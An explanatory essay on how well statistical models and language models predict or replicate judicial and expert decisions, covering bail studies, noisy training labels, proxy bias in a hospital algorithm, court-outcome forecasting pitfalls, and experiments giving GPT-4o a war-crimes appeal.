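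A more ambitious simulation let the model decide every case, so it could release people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume that those people would have behaved like similar defendants who were released. If so, the model could cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people. Under their most pessimistic assumption, that the most lenient judges were right about everyone they jailed, the cut was about 14%.

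The comparison between groups works only because judges differ in how strict they are. Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that inconsistency is similarly useful when an algorithm learns to screen job applicants. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes let through people they would usually reject, which creates something close to an experiment. If recruiters are too consistent, an algorithm trained on their decisions will copy their biases or make them worse.

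### A model of the bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model, the "predicted judge", to predict whether the judges would release a defendant. It used the same kind of facts about the defendants but no data on whether anyone came back to court. They repeated the comparison, this time jailing people in order of their predicted chance of being jailed by the judges. The table shows how many more people than the most lenient judges each method had to jail to reduce failures to appear as much as each stricter group did.

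| Group of judges | Reduction in failures to appear | Extra jailing by the actual judges | Extra jailing by the predicted judge | Extra jailing by the model of defendants' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 9.9% | 6.6 points | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Third | 13.7% | 9.6 points | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Fourth | 20.6% | 13.5 points | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Strictest | 30.7% | 22.3 points | 16.6 points | 11.2 points |

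The predicted judge beat the actual judges in every row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues say that it achieved roughly half the gain of the model that learned from defendants' behaviour. From the table's figures, the share is 43% to 52% when the gain is measured in jailing avoided, and 34% to 48% when the jailing rate is held fixed and the gain is measured in failures to appear. The predicted judge also did better than the actual judges in a national dataset of about 151,000 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large counties.

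Unlike the predicted judge, the actual judges saw how defendants behaved in court and what they were wearing. If this information had helped, they should have done better than a model that used only the records. They did worse, so whatever made them depart from their usual practice, whether a defendant's manner or the judge's own mood, must have done more harm than good on average.

That average may hide some judges who use the extra information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with some evidence that the better judges used relevant information the algorithm didn't have. A model fitted to the recorded facts would lack that information, so replacing one of these judges with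 a model could well make the decisions worse.

### Was it just the wisdom of crowds?

The predicted judge learned from many judges at once, so it may have succeeded by averaging different people's policies, as with Goldberg's 29 psychologists, and not by making any one person more consistent. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on the decisions of single judges who had at least 5,000 cases each. They report results for the seven judges with the most cases. Each of these models, applied to the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, did better than the stricter groups of judges had.

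So the gain doesn't require pooling many judges. This test is less direct than Goldberg's, however, because he compared each psychologist with a model of that same psychologist, while this test compares a model of one judge with the results of whole groups. One judge's usual policy, applied consistently, would have beaten the groups' actual decisions, but the test doesn't show how much each of the seven judges would have gained from following their own model.

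### What if the judges wanted something else?

All these comparisons score the judges on failures to appear. A judge who also cares about violence, racial fairness or a defendant's family might accept more missed court dates to serve those aims, and would then look worse than a model even though the judge had made no mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked several of these possibilities for the model of defendants' behaviour. The defendants it rated riskiest were also much more likely than others to be arrested again, and using it to decide every case would have reduced arrests for violent crime by about 15%, though it was trained only to predict missed court dates. When they limited it to jailing no more black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage.

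Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families. As indirect evidence, they cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those eight judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other eight's did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already pursuing their aims well would have had no reason to change. But judges may follow official guidelines because they expect criticism if they don't, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the judges wanted.

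The objection applies a little differently to the predicted judge. It learned from the judges' decisions, so it learned any aims that depend on the recorded facts. If judges are tougher on people charged with violent crimes, for instance, its predictions will be too. It can't learn to make an exception for a defendant who has a sick child at home, because the records don't mention the child. If judges often release people for reasons like that, some of what the study counts as noise was deliberate.

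## When does a model copy the evaluators' mistakes?

A model can learn the right rule even when 40% of the verdicts it is trained on are wrong, as long as the errors are random. If the errors cluster in one kind of case, a much smaller share of them can teach the model the wrong rule for that kind. The models of Goldberg's psychologists and of the New York bail judges did well by removing random errors. Clustered errors are harder to remove because a model fits them as if they were part of the evaluators' policy.

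### Errors that fall at random

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs officer who wants a rule for recognising smugglers by sight. During her training, colleagues search every traveller and tell her who was smuggling. Sometimes they overlook a hidden package, or blame a traveller for something another person slipped into his bag.

Suppose every verdict has the same chance *η* of being wrong, whoever the traveller is, and that *η* is below one half. Take any rule the officer might adopt, and let *d* be the share of travellers it gets wrong. The rule disagrees with a verdict if the rule is wrong and the verdict right, or if the rule is right and the verdict wrong:

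disagreement = *d*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *d*)*η* = *η* + *d*(1 − 2*η*)

Since *η* is below one half, 1 − 2*η* is positive, so disagreement grows with *d* and is lowest for a rule that makes no mistakes. If 30% of verdicts are wrong, the perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that gets 10% of travellers wrong disagrees with 34%. With enough examples, an officer who picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will very probably get the right rule or one close to it.

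The learner needs more examples as the error rate *η* approaches one half, because the gap between good and bad rules shrinks, and at one half the verdicts contain no information. By Angluin and Laird's bound, an officer whose colleagues are wrong 45% of the time needs 16 times as many examples as one whose colleagues are wrong 30% of the time.

In this example, a traveller's appearance is enough to tell whether he is a smuggler. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) also covers cases where the visible facts only make one answer more likely. The best yes/no rule then answers yes whenever yes is more likely than not. If evaluators are equally likely to get a true yes and a true no wrong, "yes" remains the more common verdict in exactly those cases, so the rule that best predicts verdicts is still the one most often right.

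Unequal error rates change the rule the model learns. Suppose searches miss 40% of smugglers but never catch an innocent traveller. In a group where 70% are smugglers, only 42% will get the verdict "smuggler", so a model trained on the verdicts will predict "innocent" for everyone in the group. It will predict "smuggler" only for groups in which more than 83% are smugglers. Developers who know the two error rates can correct for this by changing the penalties in training. Here they would penalise the model more than twice as heavily for missing a "smuggler" verdict as for a false alarm. On artificial data with 40% of the labels wrong, Natarajan and colleagues' methods still reached over 88% accuracy.

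The correction assumes that every smuggler has the same chance of escaping detection. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) calls this kind of assumption an approximation, since untrained people may fail to tell particular species apart. Most of their mistakes will then involve those species, and labels from more people who confuse the same species won't help.

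The worst case is an adversary who picks some of the examples and labels them to do the most damage. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a wide range of problems, no method can reliably succeed if the share of such examples equals or exceeds the error rate the learner will accept. If an officer wants a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time, an adversary could defeat her by corrupting 5% of her examples. The errors of evaluators who share a blind spot are neither random nor chosen to do damage.

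### Errors that cluster

Suppose raters mark claims as true or false, and 80% of the claims are ordinary. Each rater judges an ordinary claim correctly with probability 0.8. The other 20% concern popular misconceptions, such as the belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Each rater judges these correctly with probability 0.3. The overall probability that a single rater is right is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

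A model that trains on many raters' verdicts and can tell the claims apart will learn to give the verdict most raters would give. That verdict is correct for every claim except the misconceptions.

| | Ordinary claims | Misconceptions | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single rater is right | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| The majority of three raters is right | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| The model is right | 100% | 0% | 80% |
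| The model agrees with a single rater | 80% | 70% | 78% |

The model is more accurate overall than a single rater, but it is wrong about every misconception, while a single rater was wrong 70% of the time. Following the majority removes the raters' occasional slips on ordinary claims, but it also removes the minority's correct answers on misconceptions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that algorithms trained on imperfect medical data can magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them. In this example, the error rate on misconceptions rises from 70% to 100% without any fault in the algorithm.

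Testing the model on how often it agrees with raters would hide the problem, because its decisions match a new rater's 78% of the time, while those of a system that was always right would match only 70% of the time.

The model's advantage over a single rater also depends on what share of the claims are misconceptions. At 40%, both would be right 60% of the time, and above that the single rater would do better. A model that passes a test on everyday cases may therefore do badly on a different mix of claims, especially if someone is searching for the cases it misjudges.

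Whether a model copies an error also depends on its inputs. Suppose a fifth of all good essays are in messy handwriting, and examiners pass 80% of the neat good essays but only 30% of the messy ones. A model trained on scans of the pages can learn to fail good essays in messy handwriting. If it trains on typed copies, it can't tell messy from neat, and because 70% of good essays pass overall, it learns to pass them all. Removing an input in this way works only if someone knows what misleads the examiners and the model can't infer it from the remaining inputs.

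Real evaluators seem to make errors of this kind. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. They found that doctors tested too many patients who didn't need it and too few who did. A financial incentive to test might explain the unnecessary tests but would not easily explain the missed patients. The study offers suggestive evidence that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms, such as chest pain. A model trained to predict whom doctors test would probably give chest pain too much weight too.

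### Evaluators who lack information

Careful evaluators can also share an error because none of them saw a fact that mattered. The juries that convicted people on Horizon's figures did not have a full account of the system's faults. Suppose a developer later obtained a record of the faults at each branch and added it to the model's inputs, but still trained the model on the old verdicts. Because the juries had decided without this record, the model would learn to give it little or no weight. To correct the error, the developer would need some cases that people had decided with the fault record in front of them, or in which the truth had come out later.

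### Evaluators who answered a different question

Developers often want a system that decides whether something breaks a rule, but have labels that only describe it. Applying the rule to those labels seems safe. If a school bans short skirts, for example, the photographs that people labelled as showing a short skirt should be the ones that show violations.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this shortcut in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each code banned anything with at least one of three features. For instance, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, they chose 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

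One group saw only the features and reported which were present. The researchers then applied the code themselves and counted a violation if a person had reported any of the three features. A separate group read the code, decided whether the item violated it, and then said which features justified the decision. Twenty people in each group judged every item.

The people who only described the items produced more violations than the other group under all four codes, whereas a sound shortcut would have produced about the same number. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, and on 63% of the meals that people had found hard to describe consistently.

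Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers, since one mistaken "yes" out of three is enough to create a violation. However, for 11 of the 12 features, people applying a code were also less likely to report the feature. Perhaps they had already decided to be lenient and adjusted their description to fit. The researchers checked this by reversing the order of the questions on a sample of items, which made no significant difference to the verdicts.

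Context didn't explain the gap either. A third group described the items knowing what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school, and their answers still differed significantly from the verdicts of the people applying the code. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, and treat a mistaken description as less serious.

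The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items against the direct verdicts. Models that had learned from descriptions found too many violations. They were also less accurate, which in this study means they agreed less often with the people applying the code. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50% to 95% of the data.

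These sizes may not carry over elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. The experiment also doesn't establish which group was right. A strict reader of the pet code could say that a large dog is a violation and that the people applying the code were too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues assume a system should reproduce the direct verdicts, but leave open whether people should settle the facts before judging. Whichever group is right, a developer who wants one group's answers and trains on the other's will get errors biased in one direction, and more labels of the same kind won't remove them.

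### A convenient record in place of the thing wanted

Sometimes nobody has recorded the judgment that developers want, so they use existing data instead. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give the example of a recommender system whose developers hope to learn what people prefer. The system predicts what people will click on, but people can click without thinking.

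Hospitals in the United States have used a substitute of this kind to decide which patients with complex illnesses get extra help. Patients with the greatest medical needs are supposed to benefit most, but no single number in a patient's file measures need. Insurance claims show how much each patient's care cost, and sicker patients generally cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that predicts next year's costs. A large academic hospital automatically flagged patients with scores in the top 3% as candidates for its programme, though only some enrolled.

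The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health. At the score where automatic flagging began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients. These measurements matter because a count of conditions is also a convenient record, and it misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

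The algorithm did not use race as an input. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The cost record results from many decisions by patients and doctors, so a model that predicts it well will rate people who get less care as healthier than they are.

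Testing the algorithm against recorded costs reveals no problem. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, which were $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. The Society of Actuaries also scored algorithms on how well they predicted costs when it evaluated ten widely used ones, including this one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured substitute is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

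To find out how much the choice of record matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model's top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a developer who judged the two models by cost would have chosen the one that overlooked more of the sick Black patients.

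Doctors did little to correct the scores. The hospital asked them to consider enrolling patients who scored in the top 45%, and showed them information from those patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking as many patients from each score band as had enrolled, but at random, would have given 18.3%. Picking those in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

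## How well can court decisions be forecast, and what use is a forecast to a judge?

Courts publish their decisions, so researchers can train a forecasting program on the verdicts themselves instead of a stand-in like the hospital's cost records. But they often lack a description of each case as it stood before the court ruled, and many of the highest scores in this field come from programs that used descriptions judges wrote afterwards.

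### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a contest to forecast whether the US Supreme Court would affirm or reverse lower court decisions in its 2002 term. A simple program competed against 83 legal experts, most of them law professors. The program used six facts about each case, such as which court it came from and what kind of party was appealing. It forecast 75% of the outcomes correctly, while the experts' individual forecasts were right 59% of the time and their majority forecasts 66%. The program and the experts did about equally well on the votes of individual justices, forecasting 67% to 68% correctly.

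That program only worked for the nine justices then sitting. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, wanted a method that would cover the Court's whole history. They used a database in which scholars have recorded details of each case, including the parties, the legal issue and the lower court's decision. For every term from 1816 to 2015, they trained a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, on earlier terms only. It matched 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. (Studies of this kind call these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement.)

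Whether 70% is impressive depends on how well a simple rule would do. Always guessing "reverse" would have scored 63% in the last 35 terms of the study, because the Court tends to take cases that it suspects the lower court got wrong. But that rule would have done badly for most of the Court's earlier history, when affirming was more common. Katz and colleagues therefore tried guessing whichever result had been more common over the previous ten years. This rule scored 67.5% over the two centuries, though they chose ten years with hindsight, which favours it. The program's lead over it was under three percentage points for case outcomes and nearly six for justices' votes. The lead shrank after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the period a lawyer today would care about.

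Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The model's inputs came from the lower court's decision, the parties' written arguments and the hearing transcript. The table compares its forecasts for the 2024 term with several others.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Random forest, rerun for this term | 68% | 75% |
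| The same, using only what was known at the hearing | 68% | 73% |
| People on the forecasting website FantasySCOTUS | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |

The term had 56 cases, so the language model's nine-point lead over always guessing "reverse" amounts to five cases, and its lead over the website's users is about three cases. The detailed results imply that it forecast "affirm" nine times and was right seven times. It therefore missed eight of the Court's 15 affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz thinks the model defaults to "reverse" when nothing in the file points clearly either way. One term is too little to establish that it forecasts better than people. Stiglitz has since published forecasts for the 2025 term while it was under way.

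The website's users predicted more votes correctly than the model but fewer case outcomes. This can happen because a forecaster who gets eight of nine votes right in a 5–4 case may still name the wrong winner. Conversely, Feldman (2026) notes in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that someone who always picks the party that appealed will name many winners without explaining much about how the justices vote.

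A forecaster can also score well on votes by knowing little more than which justices usually side together. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, had four general-purpose language models (Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) forecast every argued case of the 2025 term. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their success on votes reflected the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. In an informal test on the previous term, described in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, a model similarly forecast too few unanimous decisions (21%, compared with an actual 42%). Newer models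 may score higher, but researchers would still have to compare them with a forecaster who guesses only along ideological lines.

### When the description gives away the decision

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated people's rights under the European Convention. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a program could predict the court's decisions from text with 79% accuracy. They tested it on 584 cases, chosen so that the court had found a violation in half of them. The program based its predictions on words and short phrases associated with each result. Journalists covering the study asked whether AI could replace judges.

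Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object that the text Aletras and colleagues used for their predictions came from the judgments, including the court's summary of the facts. They compare this to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate at breakfast. Aletras and colleagues had acknowledged the problem but argued that the court has to describe the facts neutrally and that the parties seldom dispute them. But whoever writes the summary usually knows how the case will be decided, and can dwell on the facts that support the result and leave out those that don't.

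One experiment measured how much this matters. According to Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, researchers compared models that used the facts as stated in the European court's final judgments with models that used the facts the court had published soon after receiving the complaint. The best model scored 0.92 with the later text and 0.64 with the earlier one. (The measure, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms.)

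A program can sometimes identify the outcome of a case from the wording of the decision alone. Zambrano (2025) reports in *The Judge Variable* that France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the ruling below. Zambrano suspects that cues like this explain why one program scored 98.6% on this court's decisions. The program could have reached that score without learning anything about the disputes.

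Dates can also leak information about the outcome. Katz and colleagues' program used the time between the hearing and the decision, which helps because the Court's quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. They point out that a forecaster can update this number while waiting for the ruling, but that doesn't help a lawyer who has to advise a client on the day of the hearing. When Stiglitz removed such information from the program, its score for the 2024 term fell by one case, to the same score as constant guessing, as the table shows.

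To check how common the problem is, Medvedeva and McBride collected 171 papers in English, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. They used each paper's description of its data to determine whether the researchers had tested their program on information available before the judgment. Researchers could still meet this standard if they had trained the program on judgments. Only 12 papers, about 7%, met it, and seven of those used text. Another three might have met it, but their data was private.

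The 12 papers reported scores between 56% and 79%, whereas many of the others reported more than 90%. In machine learning, "predict" often just means "classify", and a program that sorts old judgments may still be useful to someone, but it doesn't tell a litigant how a court will decide a pending case.

A program can also depend on the user to supply part of the decision. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of a system for cases about the right to a fair trial, which works out the result from the user's answers to a series of questions. Only the court can settle some of those questions. They suggest that the safest test is to record forecasts for pending cases and wait for the rulings.

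### What can a judge do with a forecast?

Suppose a program that has been right in 80% of past cases forecasts that the claimant will win the case now in front of a judge. Bex and Prakken argue that she can't conclude from the program's success rate that most of her colleagues would probably find for the claimant, or that she should do the same unless the case is unusual. Some proponents of such programs would draw both conclusions.

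The 80% rate describes a set of past cases. It will hold for future cases only if judges keep deciding them on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program's past successes didn't depend on accidental features of the data. Even then, the rate is an average over many cases, and a judge who has read the case at hand may have reason to think the forecast is more or less reliable than that.

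Bex and Prakken illustrate the point with an urn in which 80% of the balls are red and 20% are blue. If you know nothing else, you should think there is an 80% chance that the ball you take from the top is red. Now the person who filled the urn tells you that the red balls went in first, then the blue ones, and that nobody stirred them. It would be irrational to go on saying 80%. (Bex and Prakken suggest 20% instead, but if the person is telling the truth, the top ball is certain to be blue.)

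In court, the judge can know more than the program about whether a case is clear or hard. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cases are clear and the program forecasts all of them correctly, but it gets only half of the 40 hard cases right. Its success rate is 80%, but in a hard case its forecast is no better than a coin toss. The forecast doesn't show which kind of case she has. To find out, she must think the case through, and Bex and Prakken say she can then ignore the forecast.

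Bex and Prakken consider several replies. Researchers could measure the program's success rate on narrower types of case, so that the judge could look up the rate for cases like hers. But someone would have to work out which differences between cases matter legally, and many of the groups would be too small to give a reliable rate. The program could also give a probability for each case. Bex and Prakken object that these probabilities can be badly wrong. This objection is now weaker, because the probabilities that Stiglitz's model gave for votes were off by only about six percentage points on average. The judge could at least use a model like that to see that a case is hard to call. Still, a forecast of 70% is an average over all the cases that received that forecast, and she may know something that sets hers apart.

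Bex and Prakken are right that a program's success rate shouldn't replace what a judge knows about the case, but its forecast may still be useful to her. If she is leaning towards the defendant and a program with a good record predicts that the claimant will win, she may have missed something, and it could be worth reading the file again. But a forecast without reasons doesn't show her what to look for. Bex and Prakken also worry that judges would feel pressure to accept forecasts and would think less carefully.

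Bex and Prakken see more promise in programs that give legal reasons. Some older programs for American trade secret cases compared each dispute with past ones on legally relevant points, and one predicted 92% of outcomes correctly. Programs of this kind could also lay out arguments much as a lawyer would. Bex and Prakken advise a judge to assess such an argument on its merits, as she would an article in a law journal, and to disregard the program's good record. This fits Hart's view that a judge needs reasons for a ruling, which a forecast of the ruling cannot give her.

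In a sequel, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken point out that if every judge had to follow the same program, the same case would get the same ruling from any judge. The program's forecasts would also immediately become 100% correct, even those based on mistaken rulings in its training data. But similar cases would not necessarily get similar rulings, because a program that works from text may miss a small difference in wording that matters a great deal in law.

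In the sequel, Bex and Prakken concede that they would have no objection in principle to judges always following the program if research showed that this led to fewer mistakes than studying each case, and if the aim of judging were to minimize mistakes over the long run. A bank reasons this way when it lends according to a customer's statistical group, because it cares about total losses. The customer would prefer the bank to look at his own circumstances. Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures are closer to what the customer wants, since they aim at justice in the individual case.

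The two aims are closer than this suggests, because each mistake avoided is also a just result for somebody. But people would lose the chance to have a judge consider whatever makes their case different. The harder problem is getting evidence of mistakes. In the New York bail study, researchers could use missed court dates to count some of the judges' mistakes. Most rulings leave no such record, so a test can show only that the program agrees with judges.

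### Advising clients and settling cases

A forecast is more useful to a lawyer than to a judge because clients want a prediction, as Holmes observed. The lawyer still has more information about the case than the program does, so the urn argument also applies to lawyers, and the forecast should be only one part of their advice.

A probability is more useful than a yes or no for deciding whether to settle. A client with a £100,000 claim might be offered £75,000. Ignoring legal costs, a 70% chance of winning makes going to court worth £70,000 on average, so the client should probably accept. If the chance is 90%, the offer is too low. A program that predicted only who would win would give the same forecast in both cases. This is why Stiglitz checks whether the model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen, which earlier studies of Supreme Court forecasting hadn't reported.

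The program also has to work with the information the client has at the time. Medvedeva and McBride note that people who complain to the European Court of Human Rights could use the court's early summary of their case to decide whether to settle, but the summary doesn't exist until the court has taken up the complaint. Two studies used these summaries. Programs reached 75% in the first and 65% to 68% in the later one, which had fewer cases. A lawyer can supply the legal reasoning that the program lacks, but Medvedeva and McBride consider an explanation essential for people without a lawyer.

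Widespread forecasting could slow change in the law. Stiglitz observes that claims which look hopeless under current law sometimes lead a court to change it. If good forecasts persuade those claimants to settle or give up, courts will have fewer occasions to reconsider old rulings. Pasquale and Cashwell add that richer litigants are likely to benefit most from the technology.

Stiglitz also proposes using forecasts to find areas where the law gives people too little guidance, reasoning that unpredictable rulings leave citizens unsure how to behave. In the 2024 term, the model correctly predicted only 60% of criminal procedure cases, compared with 92% of cases about the courts' own powers, though these figures come from only ten and twelve cases, respectively. But rulings can be predictable for reasons other than clear law. The model correctly predicted 90% of the decisions issued in June,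 when the Court tends to announce its most controversial ones, and Stiglitz attributes this largely to familiar ideological divisions.

### Finding differences between judges

If two judges would decide the same case differently, a program that knows which of them is sitting should forecast better than one that doesn't. Zambrano tested this on French appeal court rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The law lists things for the judge to consider but doesn't say how to weigh them. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges who had made more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. (France makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their behaviour, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words.)

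The study's best single-judge model had an F1 score of 92.85 out of 100 and its general model scored 82.63, but these scores come from different sets of rulings: 63 by one judge for the first, and 2,376 by many other judges for the second. When both kinds of model forecast the same judge's rulings, the single-judge model did better for all 13 judges with one statistical method, by about five points on average, and for nine of the 13 with each of two other methods.

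Knowing the judge seems to improve forecasts, but the size of the gain is doubtful. A language model had extracted the facts of each case from the judgment, and one of those facts, whether each parent was fit to care for the child, is partly the judge's own conclusion. The data also has a separate ruling for each child in a family. If Zambrano's random split put one child in the training data and a sibling in the test data, the single-judge model had already been trained on the family's case and the general model hadn't.

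In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) looked for differences between judges in 112,312 civil cases from US district courts, where most federal cases start. These courts assign cases to judges at random, and they checked that the types of case each judge received were consistent with random assignment. Claimants won about 25% of the time overall. For 38% of the 2,394 judges, the claimants' success rate differed from that average by a statistically significant amount, whereas chance alone would produce such a difference for about 10% of judges. Some of the excess over 10% reflects where and when the judges sat.

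Mahari and Lera also recorded which earlier cases each judge had cited in the first tenth of their career, and used only those citations to forecast the judge's later rulings. For 6% to 8% of judges, the forecasts beat chance by a statistically significant margin. A judge's early citations shouldn't affect who wins an unrelated lawsuit years later, so a successful forecast is a warning sign. Mahari and Lera stress that it doesn't show the judge is biased. Someone would have to read the cases to find out, since a judge with an unusual record may even be the one applying the law correctly.

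## What happens when a language model decides the case itself?

A court forecasting program is meant to predict the judge's ruling. Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model the case file and ask it to decide the case itself. If its ruling differs from the judges', either the model or the judges may have got the law wrong. Two experiments first run on real judges help show which, because the researchers wrote the case files and chose the law they contained.

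### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one. A senior officer had supplied an army that attacked civilians during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and an international tribunal had convicted him of aiding the army's crimes. On appeal, he argued that the prosecution should also have proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

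Some judges received an earlier tribunal decision that such proof was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The others received a decision that such proof was necessary, which supported reversal. The researchers also varied the defendant. He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Law professors in a survey expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

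Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, 25 times in each of the four versions. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from summaries it had written. The table also includes 91 law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had tested on the same case. (The percentages are worked out from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.)

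| Share upholding the conviction | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported doing so and 76% when it didn't. The defendant's character made no statistically significant difference to its decisions. The judges upheld 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the other defendant's, and the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

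With 31 judges spread over four versions, any one percentage could easily be a fluke. The finding that precedent had only a weak effect is probably not a fluke, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries in which the effect was "barely detectable".

Posner and Saran measure how closely a model resembles the judges by averaging the gap between them over the four versions. GPT-4o's average gap was 21 percentage points, while a program that upheld every conviction without reading the file would have had a gap of 22 points. When they reran the experiment on newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent more faithfully than GPT-4o had, and so resembled the judges much less. Its gap was 58 to 60 points, about what a program would get by following the precedent every time.

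### Telling the model to act like a judge

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They first asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction if they heard this appeal. It predicted 18 for three versions and 17 for the fourth, so its predictions did not show which version would split the judges.

Next they told GPT-4o that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. It then mentioned the reconciliation work in its rulings, but dismissed it as irrelevant and upheld the conviction. They also gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a killing. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide.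 But when they told it to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers after only one of the changes, when it was asked as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right. It then approved of the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the unsympathetic one's. Posner and Saran count this as bringing GPT-4o closer to the judges, but as they describe it, the effect is the opposite of the one seen in the judges, who were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant.

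They suggest that language models learn the "official story" of judging from legal texts, in which judges apply rules and leave their feelings out. That would fit with the judges not mentioning the defendant when they gave their reasons. A model trained on opinions like these would learn how judges justify their rulings but have little chance to learn what else influences them.

Most of the newer models also decided more like the students than like the judges. But some responded to the defendant's character, perhaps because they could read the full documents, while GPT-4o's summaries had left out the relevant details.

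### Kansas law or Nebraska law?

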